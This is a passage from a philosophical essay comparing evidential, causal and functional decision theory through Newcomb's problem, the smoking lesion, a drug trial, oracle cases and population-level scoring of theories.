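Overall, 45.5% of the treated patients died, compared with 15% of the untreated ones, because the drug went mostly to patients who were already in danger. But the drug lowered the death rate both for them and for patients in less danger. A CDT agent intervenes on the treatment, which leaves the new patient equally likely to be in either condition. Her risk of death is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5% with the drug and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% without it, so she should get the drug.

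The critic challenged users of EDT to solve such problems without any causal vocabulary. A defender of EDT answered that the study's figures are not the agent's world model. The agent needs the probability that this patient dies given that the agent herself gives the drug. She knows nothing about the patient's condition, so her decision is no evidence about it, and conditioning on her decision also gives 27.5% and 35%. The defender was happy to use causal graphs to get from the study to a model of the agent's situation, but said that this step, though hard, isn't part of the decision problem.

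The critic replied that anyone who uses the causal calculus is using CDT or an extension of it, because that is what "CDT" means. The defender thought this was like forbidding EDT agents to use Pythagoras's theorem. Yet both would treat the patient and correct for the condition of the patients in the study. The defender makes the correction while building the model, and the critic counts it as part of the decision theory.

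In a similar argument over whether causal surgery is itself a decision theory, one participant said that a claim still in dispute was about definitions, and that the two sides didn't seem to disagree on substance.

A more general argument also supports calling the dispute verbal. Meek and Glymour showed that an agent can often get CDT's figures by conditioning in an enlarged model. Gibbard and Harper gave a translation in the other direction by proving that, on certain assumptions about conditionals, the probability of "if I were to do *a*, *o* would happen", given that one does *a*, equals the probability of *o* given *a*. For example, if an agent takes one box, then "if I were to take one box, it would be full" is true exactly when the box is full.

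A CDT agent who evaluates each action with the credences she would have after learning that she had taken it gets the same totals as EDT. In Newcomb's problem, her credence that the opaque box is full would be 0.99 after learning that she takes only that box and 0.01 after learning that she takes both, so she would take one box.

These translations work by changing which credences go into the formula. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) points out that the difference between the theories disappears if evidential theorists may justify their conditional probabilities in any way they like. An evidential theorist could stipulate that the probability of cancer given smoking equals the probability of cancer under an intervention to smoke. She would then smoke in the lesion case without mentioning a craving or an intervention variable. Vassend presumes that no evidential theorist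 would accept this solution, and concludes that the debate has substance only if there are limits on how an agent may arrive at her conditional probabilities.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is best, because "better" can mean at least eight things. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one could ask who would do better if a miracle overrode the agent's physical makeup at the moment of choice. The prediction would then no longer have to match the choice, so taking both boxes would earn an extra thousand. One could also ask which people actually end up richer, and the answer is those who take one box. According to the post, once the question is precise enough, there is nothing left to debate.

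The post gives the example of "Floating Decision Theory", which recommends that a person falling past the fifth floor of the Empire State Building float to the ground. Floating would have the better outcome, but this hardly counts in favour of the theory. According to the post, Newcomb's case has a similar problem, because we have to treat the choice as free while assuming that it isn't. One reader objected that a decision theory only has to specify how to handle the decisions one faces, so the fact that nobody ever has the option of floating is not a defect in a theory.

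"Better" is ambiguous in the way the post describes, but removing the ambiguity doesn't tell the agent whether to take one box or both. She can accept that a miracle would earn her another thousand and that one-boxers are richer, and still have to decide which fact to base her choice on. The post says this depends on what we want to achieve, but she and everyone who disagrees with her want money, so a difference in goals doesn't explain their disagreement.

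### When the direction of an arrow is in doubt

The critic said the drug problem has the same form as the smoking lesion. That is true for a CDT agent but not for an EDT agent, because the smoker is deciding about her own body. Her lesion may influence her decision, whereas a patient's condition can't influence someone who knows nothing about it.

Suppose a smoker can't detect her lesion and is unsure whether smoking causes the lesion or the lesion causes smoking. Her credence in the first is again *r*, and her credence in the second is 1 − *r*. In his doctoral dissertation, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, Stern (2016) handles such uncertainty by averaging over causal models, each of which pairs a causal graph with a probability distribution.

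The smoker has two graphs with the same distribution, and therefore two hypotheses. With the totals calculated earlier for each causal story, CDT gives

$$EU_{CDT}(\text{smoke}) = 109{,}000\,r + 501{,}000\,(1-r) = 501{,}000 - 392{,}000\,r$$

$$EU_{CDT}(\text{refrain}) = 892{,}000\,r + 500{,}000\,(1-r) = 500{,}000 + 392{,}000\,r$$

Smoking is ahead by 1,000 − 784,000*r*, which gives the threshold found earlier, 1 in 784, or about 0.0013.

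For EDT, smoking is worth 109,000 and refraining 892,000 under both hypotheses, so she refrains whatever *r* is. Her choice also isn't evidence about the direction of the arrow, because half the population smokes under both hypotheses. If a CDT agent and an EDT agent have the same utilities and the same credences, including an *r* of 0.001, the CDT agent values smoking at 500,608 and refraining at 500,392, so it smokes, while the EDT agent refrains.

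Above the threshold both agents refrain, but they differ in how much utility they would give up to learn whether smoking causes the lesion or the lesion causes smoking. Suppose *r* is 0.5, and somebody offers to run the coin-toss experiment described earlier and report the result. Without the experiment, the CDT agent refrains and expects 696,000. With it, she has an even chance of learning that smoking causes the lesion, in which case she refrains and expects 892,000. Otherwise she learns that the lesion causes smoking, so she smokes and expects 501,000. The average is 696,500, so she would give up as much as 500 units of utility for the result. The EDT agent would refrain whatever the experiment found, so she wouldn't give up any.

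An evidential theorist can make *r* matter by adding an intervention variable to the model and conditioning on "I intervene to smoke". She then gets the CDT agent's totals for every value of *r* and would also pay up to 500 for the experiment, but she is evaluating a different event from "I smoke".

Changing the agent's beliefs can also produce the same totals. An EDT agent may be certain that the lesion causes smoking but only 99.9% confident that she is intervening. If she conditions on "I smoke" and "I refrain", the formulas given earlier for an agent in doubt about intervening yield 500,608 and 500,392, the same totals as for the CDT agent who is 99.9% confident that the lesion causes smoking. Somebody who saw only their choices, or even their arithmetic, couldn't tell the two agents apart. But the CDT agent would want to learn the direction of causation between the lesion and smoking,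 while the EDT agent, who already knows that, would want to learn whether she is intervening.

The agent could also be wrong about whether she is intervening. Stern imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor would be right in every possible case. An intervention would be independent of the prediction, so in some possible case the choice would differ from the prediction. Since this can't happen, she can't be intervening. A perfect record over a hundred trials wouldn't rule out an intervention, because the predictor might still fail in some case that never arose. Stern thinks the agent still has a genuine decision to make. On his view, agents should sometimes regard themselves as intervening, sometimes not, and sometimes be unsure.

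The theories can also disagree when the agent is certain of the causal graph. In an example of Stern's, smoking damages the body in a way that promotes lung cancer, but a gene makes people both more likely to smoke and less likely to get cancer. The two effects cancel exactly. Suppose half the population has the gene, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it.

| | Cancer rate among smokers | Cancer rate among non-smokers |
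|---|---|---|
| Gene | 40% | 10% |
| No gene | 90% | 60% |

Out of every 100 people, 50 smoke. Of the smokers, 40 have the gene, and 16 of them get cancer. The other 10 don't have it, and 9 of them get cancer, for a total of 25. Of the 50 non-smokers, 10 have the gene, and 1 of them gets cancer. The other 40 don't have it, and 24 of them get cancer, again for a total of 25. Smoking is therefore no evidence about whether someone gets cancer, although it adds 30 percentage points to everyone's risk.

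With the utilities from the lesion case, EDT values smoking 1,000 higher than refraining, which is what smoking is worth in itself. Under an intervention, the chance of cancer is 65% for smoking and 35% for refraining, so CDT values smoking at 351,000 and refraining at 650,000. This time the EDT agent smokes and the CDT agent refrains. If the gene works only through a craving that the agent can notice, the EDT agent also refrains, because smoking raises her chance of cancer by 30 percentage points whether or not she has the craving. Without such evidence, both agents can know the graph and every probability in it and still choose differently.

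### A computer best left alone

In most of the examples so far, the trouble comes from a correlation between the agent's choice and something she doesn't control. Vassend argues that EDT has a problem even without one. Suppose your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. You have no technical skill, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, and two claims seem to explain why:

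- Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
- Interfering with it in any way will lower that probability.

Together they imply that leaving it alone is best, even if you can't estimate any of the probabilities. Vassend thinks that a decision theory should be able to represent this inference, and that CDT can but EDT can't.

His model is a small system with a hidden state and a component that usually adjusts to match it. The system works exactly when the two match. For illustration, suppose the hidden state is equally likely to be either of two settings and the component matches it 90% of the time, so the system works with probability 0.9. For a CDT agent, forcing the component into either setting lowers that probability to 0.5, because it cuts the component's link to the hidden state, and leaving the system alone keeps it at 0.9, because nothing in the graph changes.

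An EDT agent has a single probability distribution, in which her credence that the system works is an average over her possible actions:

$$P(\text{works}) = \sum_{a} P(\text{works} \mid a)\, P(a)$$

On the first claim, one term, the probability given that she leaves the system alone, equals this average. On the second, all the other terms are below it. But an average can't equal its largest term if the smaller ones have any weight. For example, if she is 80% confident that she will leave the system alone, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and leaving it alone raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9.

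Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent has credences about her own actions, and Vassend doesn't want to rely on such credences. He requires only that her credence in an outcome equal some weighted average of her credences in it given each action. For example, a student who gives herself a 20% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't can't rationally be 90% confident of passing, whatever she thinks she will do.

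This requirement is too weak for Vassend's proof. If all the weight goes to leaving the system alone, the average is 0.9 and both claims are true. Nothing in his assumptions excludes this case, because he treats conditional probabilities as basic, so they can exist even for actions with a probability of zero. The contradiction follows only if interfering has some positive weight. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who is still deciding, but he needs to add it to his premises.

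Vassend accepts that an evidential theorist can reach the right choice by adding her action to the causal graph. Conditioning then gives 0.9 for leaving the system alone and 0.5 for interfering. But to infer that leaving it alone is best, she compares a distribution for the undisturbed system with one that includes her own actions, and Vassend sees no evidentialist reason for her to keep both.

A reviewer suggested that she could drop the first claim and say that leaving the computer alone makes it more likely to work. Vassend thinks this has a drawback. If the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it is natural to be two thirds confident that it will get through next week without malfunctioning. The CDT agent can use that figure both as her present credence and as her credence supposing she leaves the computer alone, but an EDT agent who might interfere can't use it for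 both.

She can, however, use the record for the second, which is the one she needs, because it comes from weeks when she left the computer alone. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will open the case, and that this would halve the computer's chance of getting through next week. Her credence that it gets through should then be 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6. This is lower than ⅔ because she may open the case, which is a good reason to be less confident. A good forecast of anything she could influence depends on what she might do, though Vassend finds it strange that she has to consider her own actions first.

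Both theories therefore recommend leaving the computer alone. Several reviewers and commentators told Vassend that how an agent arrives at her conditional probabilities is up to her, and that EDT only says what to do with them. He answers that a complete theory of rational action should also explain why one act is better than another. They disagree about whether a decision theory has to provide that explanation, but their disagreement doesn't affect what happens to the computer.

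### Which questions are verbal

Whether the correction for the patients' condition belongs to the model or to the theory is a question about words, because the critic and the defender of EDT would treat the same patients and want the same further data. Whether every use of the *do* operation should count as CDT is also a question about words. The disagreement about the computer is mostly about words, but Vassend and his reviewers do disagree about what a theory of rational action should explain.

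Whether the smoker's credence about the direction of the arrow should affect her choice is more than a verbal question, because two agents who disagree only about this can act differently. One smokes or pays for an experiment, and the other doesn't. Whether her option is smoking or intervening to smoke is also more than a verbal question. Anyone can define "option" either way, but a smoker who is almost certain that the lesion causes smoking will act differently depending on which definition she uses. Whether she is in fact intervening depends on what causes her choice, and evidence bears on that.

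Where to draw the line between model and theory also matters when a statistician builds a model for somebody else to use, because the statistician has to know what to hand over. For the smoking lesion, the table of eight probabilities would be enough for an EDT agent but not for a CDT agent.

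## Telling a bad model from a bad decision theory

A statistician gives a smoker a causal graph in which the lesion causes smoking. The smoker follows CDT, so she smokes. If smoking actually causes the lesion, she loses 783,000 units of utility on average, using the earlier figures. It would be unfair to blame CDT, because it would have recommended not smoking if the graph had been correct.

The board that relied on a decision market went wrong by comparing the wrong prices, even though its rule and the traders' beliefs were both sound.

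A bad result can therefore come from the model, from the way an agent supposes that she acts, or from her rule for choosing. Which of these faults count against a decision theory depends on what the theory includes. Critics of EDT say that someone who gives up smoking to avoid bad news about a lesion has supposed her action in the wrong way, by conditioning on it. This is a criticism of EDT only if conditioning is part of the theory. Causal theorists usually insist that it is, but they face the same question about what CDT includes when CDT seems to give bad advice.

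### A bet you know you will lose

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses agents who have learned something about the future from an oracle, such as a time traveller. Many philosophers think these cases raise new problems for CDT. Gallow argues that some of them are instead problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which are theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

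He calculates the value of an action from three ingredients. *P*(*w*) is the agent's credence that *w* is the actual world, *T*ₐ(*w*, *v*) is the probability, in world *w*, that world *v* would result if she took action *a*, and *U*(*v*) is the utility of *v*:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} P(w) \sum_{v} T_a(w, v)\; U(v)$$

In one of his cases, somebody is about to flip a fair coin. You can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if the coin lands heads, so you would gain $100 or lose $50. Before you decide, the oracle tells you that the coin will land tails.

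A causal theorist might reason that because the coin is fair, it would have a 50% chance of landing heads if you were to bet. Betting is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = $25, and not betting is worth $0. This calculation gives $25 in every world, including those where the coin lands tails, so the oracle's news makes no difference and CDT apparently recommends a bet that you know you will lose.

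Gallow and the philosopher Jack Spencer agree that this is terrible advice but disagree about its source. Spencer rejects the 50% figure. He thinks that if you know from the oracle that the coin will land tails, its chance of landing heads is zero. If he is right, the bad advice comes from a mistake in the model.

Gallow accepts the 50% and blames *T*ₐ. He argues that the chance of an outcome given an action can differ from the probability that the outcome would occur if you took the action. His evidence is an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose you refuse a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had taken the bet, you would have won" seems certain, although the chance of heads was only 50%. When we imagine you betting, we keep the coin's result the same because your bet has no influence on it.

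How much you hold fixed determines what the bet is worth. Here *c* is your credence that you will bet:

| What you hold fixed when you suppose that you bet | Value of betting, given the oracle's news |
|---|---|
| The coin's 50% chance, but not how it lands | 25 |
| How it lands, but only in worlds where you do bet | 25 − 75*c* |
| How it lands, in every world | −50 |

The middle row follows from a principle that some causal theorists accept: if you do act in some way, then what would happen if you acted that way is whatever does happen. This isn't enough to solve the problem, because betting still has a positive value if you are less than a third confident that you will bet, even though you know that the coin will land tails whatever you do. Gallow therefore argues for the last row, in which you hold fixed everything that doesn't causally depend on your choice. CDT then recommends refusing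 the bet, with no change to your beliefs or to the rule of maximising expected utility.

### Whether CDT can disown the mistake

Gallow uses "causal decision theory" for any theory that maximises the formula above, however the theory defines *T*ₐ, so he can say that the bad advice didn't come from CDT. He acknowledges that this defence doesn't work for every such theory. Lewis's version effectively uses the chance of each outcome given the action, so it recommends the bet if the chance of heads is still 50%.

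This weakens the defence. A formula with *T*ₐ left blank doesn't recommend refusing the bet either, so the umbrella theory is blameless partly because it recommends nothing. The same defence could also clear it of blame for almost anything. In another case, the oracle has told a pauper that he will survive tomorrow's battle, and he must decide whether to spend his savings on armour. The philosopher Adam Bales showed that a causal theorist can get either answer by choosing a suitable *T*ₐ.

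Gallow has a good reply, which is that a causal theorist can't choose a new *T*ₐ for each case. He says that both versions Bales used to get a firm answer about the armour give bad advice in the coin case or a similar one. Cases can therefore test a way of supposing, and so a complete version of CDT, even if they don't test the umbrella theory.

Hedden argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that an agent should evaluate an action by what would probably happen if she took it, and that this theory is different from CDT and better. He supports this partly with cases in which an action causes a good outcome that would have happened anyway, as when two people press a button at the same moment and either press would have been enough. Gallow replies in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) that Hedden's theory is a version of CDT, and by far the most popular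 one.

If that is right, most versions of CDT are about what would happen if the agent acted, so they need an account of what "would" means. If that account is faulty, the only remedy is a better one. But Gallow is still justified in calling the coin case a problem about supposition. Morgenbesser's observation concerns a bet you have already refused, so the faulty account gives the wrong answer even when nobody has a decision to make.

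Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend CDT in a similar way against cases like Ahmed's bet, in which the past and the laws of nature determine what the agent does. They think these cases only force us to distinguish the counterfactuals that matter for deliberation from other counterfactuals. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* offers an account on which neither the laws nor the distant past would have been different if you had chosen differently. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains this account but argues against it, so causal theorists can't yet assume they have the account they need.

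Some trouble remains even with the *T*ₐ that Gallow favours. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which has a two-thirds chance of landing heads, or a white one, which has a two-thirds chance of landing tails. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. The oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails.

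If you flip the black coin, you lose $90. If you flip the white one, the oracle's news was about that coin, and flipping the black one instead would have been worth ⅔ × 90 − ⅓ × 90 = $30 on average. With *c* as your credence that you will flip the black coin, flipping it is worth

$$-90c + 30(1-c) = 30 - 120c$$

CDT therefore recommends the black coin if *c* is below a quarter and the white coin if it is above. The advice changes as you become confident that you will follow it. Gallow considers this a real fault in CDT, though an old one, since the same thing happens in Death in Damascus. He attributes this fault to the rule for choosing and has explored other rules.

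He also describes a disagreement between EDT and CDT that is hard to attribute to a bad model. Santa has given either you or your sister a toy and the other a lump of coal, and you may put a sticker on either parcel. The oracle tells you that the parcel with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. An EDT agent who wants the toy puts the sticker on her own parcel. A CDT agent is indifferent, because a sticker can't change what is inside.

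They would still disagree if both were certain that putting on the sticker was an intervention in Meek and Glymour's sense, because the oracle's news links the sticker to the toy however the agent comes to choose. Gallow concludes that the two theories disagree about how to choose, not just about what kind of event a choice is.

### Making everyone follow the same theory

Arguments from cases like these rely on judgements about which advice is bad. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare a theory gets Newcomb's problem right without defining what it means for a theory to do well. In his 2026 preprint he proposes a definition, and to apply it he represents an agent's decision theory and her world model with separate variables.

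For the smoking lesion, let *D* be the agent's decision theory and *M* her model. *G* records whether she has the lesion, *A* whether she smokes, *Y* whether she gets cancer, and *U* her utility. Leaving out the chance factors that also feed into each variable, his equations are

$$M := f_M(D) \qquad A := f_A(D, M, G) \qquad Y := f_Y(G, A) \qquad U := f_U(A, Y)$$

where the variables on the right of each equation cause the one on the left. If an agent follows EDT or CDT, *D* and *M* completely determine what she does. The lesion can therefore influence smoking only among people who follow neither theory.

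*D* appears in the equation for *M* because an agent's theory may affect her beliefs. Sjölander suggests that a CDT agent, who needs to know what smoking causes, might think about it more carefully than an EDT agent would. Teaching somebody a decision theory could therefore change both what she believes and how she acts on those beliefs.

He then imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. The score of a theory *d* is *E*(*U*(*d*)), the average utility that would result if everyone's *D* were set to *d*. This score includes the effects of any change in people's models. If learning a theory made people careless about their beliefs, that theory would score badly even if its rule for choosing were perfect.

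For this reason, the score ranks the theories only under assumptions about the models. Suppose that the lesion causes smoking and everybody has an accurate model. People average 501,000 if they all follow CDT and smoke, and 500,000 if they all follow EDT and refrain. (The EDT formula gives 892,000 for refraining, but the actual average is lower because half the population still has the lesion.) Now suppose instead that smoking causes the lesion, but people who learn CDT come to believe that the lesion causes smoking. They all smoke and average 109,000, while the followers of EDT refrain and average 892,000.

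A theory could also affect utility without affecting what anybody chooses. In Sjölander's example, CDT makes people so introspective that their mental well-being suffers.

He therefore makes two assumptions. One is that people have "correct subjective models", by which he means only that each agent is right about the figures her own theory uses. An EDT agent must know the average utility of people who smoke and of people who don't. She may be completely wrong about what smoking causes. A CDT agent must know what the average would be if everyone were made to smoke or to refrain, but she may be wrong about the people who actually do. (For EDT this brings back the circularity described earlier, since what people do depends on their models. Sjölander answers that the model comes first and helps to bring about the facts that it matches.)

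The other assumption is that a theory affects utility only through the act it selects. Together they imply that CDT scores at least as high as EDT. Since the figures are averages for the whole population, all the followers of a theory choose the same act. Making everyone follow theory *d* then has the same effect on utility as making everyone perform the act that *d* selects. CDT selects the act for which that effect is best, so

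$$E(U(\text{CDT})) = \max_{a} E(U(a)) \;\ge\; E(U(\text{EDT}))$$

The proof is short because, under these assumptions, the score is the quantity that CDT already maximises. An evidential theorist might suspect that the score favours CDT from the start, and might prefer to compare people who already follow each theory, without making anyone switch. In the lesion example, this comparison gives the same result. Nothing links the lesion to the theory people follow, so it is equally common in both groups, and the CDT group is still 1,000 ahead.

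She has a better objection to what Sjölander counts as a correct model, in which an EDT agent uses the averages for the whole population. Defenders of EDT denied that figures from a drug trial are an agent's probabilities for her own decision, and they could say the same here. If they are right, EDT lost 1,000 because of a bad model.

Sjölander also thinks it odd for individuals to maximise an average. He proposes "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to maximise what her own utility would be. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and not smoking is better for the other 40%, and each person gets a utility of 1 from her better option and 0 from the other. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. The average rises to 1 under personal decision theory, because each person chooses the option that is better for her.

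Sjölander proves that, on his assumptions, no theory scores higher than personal decision theory. But agents who follow it do better because they know more: a correct model for personal decision theory includes exactly what each act would bring to the particular agent, while a correct model for CDT includes only the average. On the usual understanding of CDT, an agent who knew as much about herself would make the same choice as a follower of personal decision theory, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have had this in mind all along.

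### The score in Newcomb's problem

For Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one, and let *Y* now stand for the prediction. Sjölander lets *D* influence *Y*, because an agent's theory might show in her eye movements, body language or brain activity. The theory then affects her winnings through both the prediction and her choice, so the theorem no longer applies.

With correct models, CDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which making people follow CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The difference between the scores is

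$$E(U(\text{CDT})) - E(U(\text{EDT})) = x - z\Delta$$

CDT therefore scores higher only if Δ is below *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 for the usual sums.

If the predictor would be 99% accurate whichever theory the policy-maker chose, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. EDT averages 990,000 and CDT 11,000. But suppose the predictor relies entirely on people's education, which currently determines which theory they follow. If the policy-maker changes people's theories without changing their past education, the predictions stay the same, so Δ is zero and CDT scores 1,000 higher.

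In both stories, the predictor could have been right 99% of the time before the change. In the second, people who already follow EDT are much richer than people who follow CDT, but making more people follow EDT wouldn't make them richer. Someone who scores theories must therefore choose between conditioning on a theory and intervening on it, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem faces the same choice about her act. Sjölander intervenes, as a causal theorist would.

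### Which theory to promote and which boxes to take

A causal theorist can accept all these figures and still recommend taking both boxes. If the policy-maker teaches people before the prediction, she may influence it, so under CDT she should teach them to take one box if Δ is above 0.001. The agent in front of the boxes faces a different decision, because the agent chooses after the prediction and can't change it. If the policy-maker waits until an hour after the predictions, Δ is zero and CDT gets the higher score.

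Yudkowsky and Soares use the same contrast. A CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to take one box if it is offered before the predictor makes her forecast, but in the lesion case it will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, since that wouldn't reduce its risk of cancer. They take this as evidence that the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions. A causal theorist can agree, and add that an action worth committing to before the forecast may still be a bad choice after it.

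It is also easy to invent cases where promoting a theory is useful even though it has no other merit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the action that comes first alphabetically, and a predictor who rewards only its followers. Causal theorists have said Newcomb's problem is similar, because the predictor rewards irrational people.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless judge theories by utility achieved, meaning the average utility an agent could expect from facing the problem repeatedly. They reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. They call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, but the alphabetical predictor's problem is not.

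They suggest measuring an agent who will face both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. With a 99% accurate predictor and the figures used here, the average totals are:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 990,000 | 500,000 | 1,490,000 |
| CDT | 11,000 | 501,000 | 512,000 |
| FDT | 990,000 | 501,000 | 1,491,000 |

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains why someone might care about such totals. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who varies one thing and observes the effect. If we vary the agent's act in Newcomb's problem and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns 1,000 more. If we instead vary the theory she follows and let the predictor respond, theories that recommend taking one box do better. In the lesion case, smoking does better either way, because neither the act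 nor the theory affects who has the lesion.

According to Greene, one-boxers and two-boxers can both care about causes and disagree only about whether to test acts or theories. He thinks the best reason to test theories is that once agents have equal abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd if being rational still put some of them at a disadvantage. He also says Newcomb's predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, not irrationality. If causal theorists think one-boxing is irrational, he says, they should accept that rational agents end up poorer.

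Greene excludes mistakes in the model from the test by requiring agents to have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. He points out that a flu medicine isn't at fault if it fails to cure people who only believe they have the flu. He also excludes rewards that depend on which theory an agent follows, so a demon that killed everyone who followed CDT wouldn't count against the theory.

Another restriction causes more trouble for Greene's view. He says that if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent, not how rationally the agent decides. A causal theorist can ask why a forecast made yesterday is any different, since she can't influence that one now either. Greene answers that her theory could have influenced yesterday's forecast. That is true if she already followed the theory yesterday, but that influence is in the past,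 and she has to decide what to do today. Anyone who thinks only the effects of today's choice matter has no reason to accept his test.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't have a general measure for comparing theories, or a formal definition of a fair problem. Suppose somebody punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. Intuitively this is unfair to her, although the punishment depends only on what people do. Comparing total payoffs doesn't show that such cases should be excluded, so they need a separate judgement about fairness.

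The totals also depend on the models the agents receive. An FDT agent whose graph lacks the arrow from her decision procedure to the prediction takes both boxes, so her total falls to CDT's 512,000.
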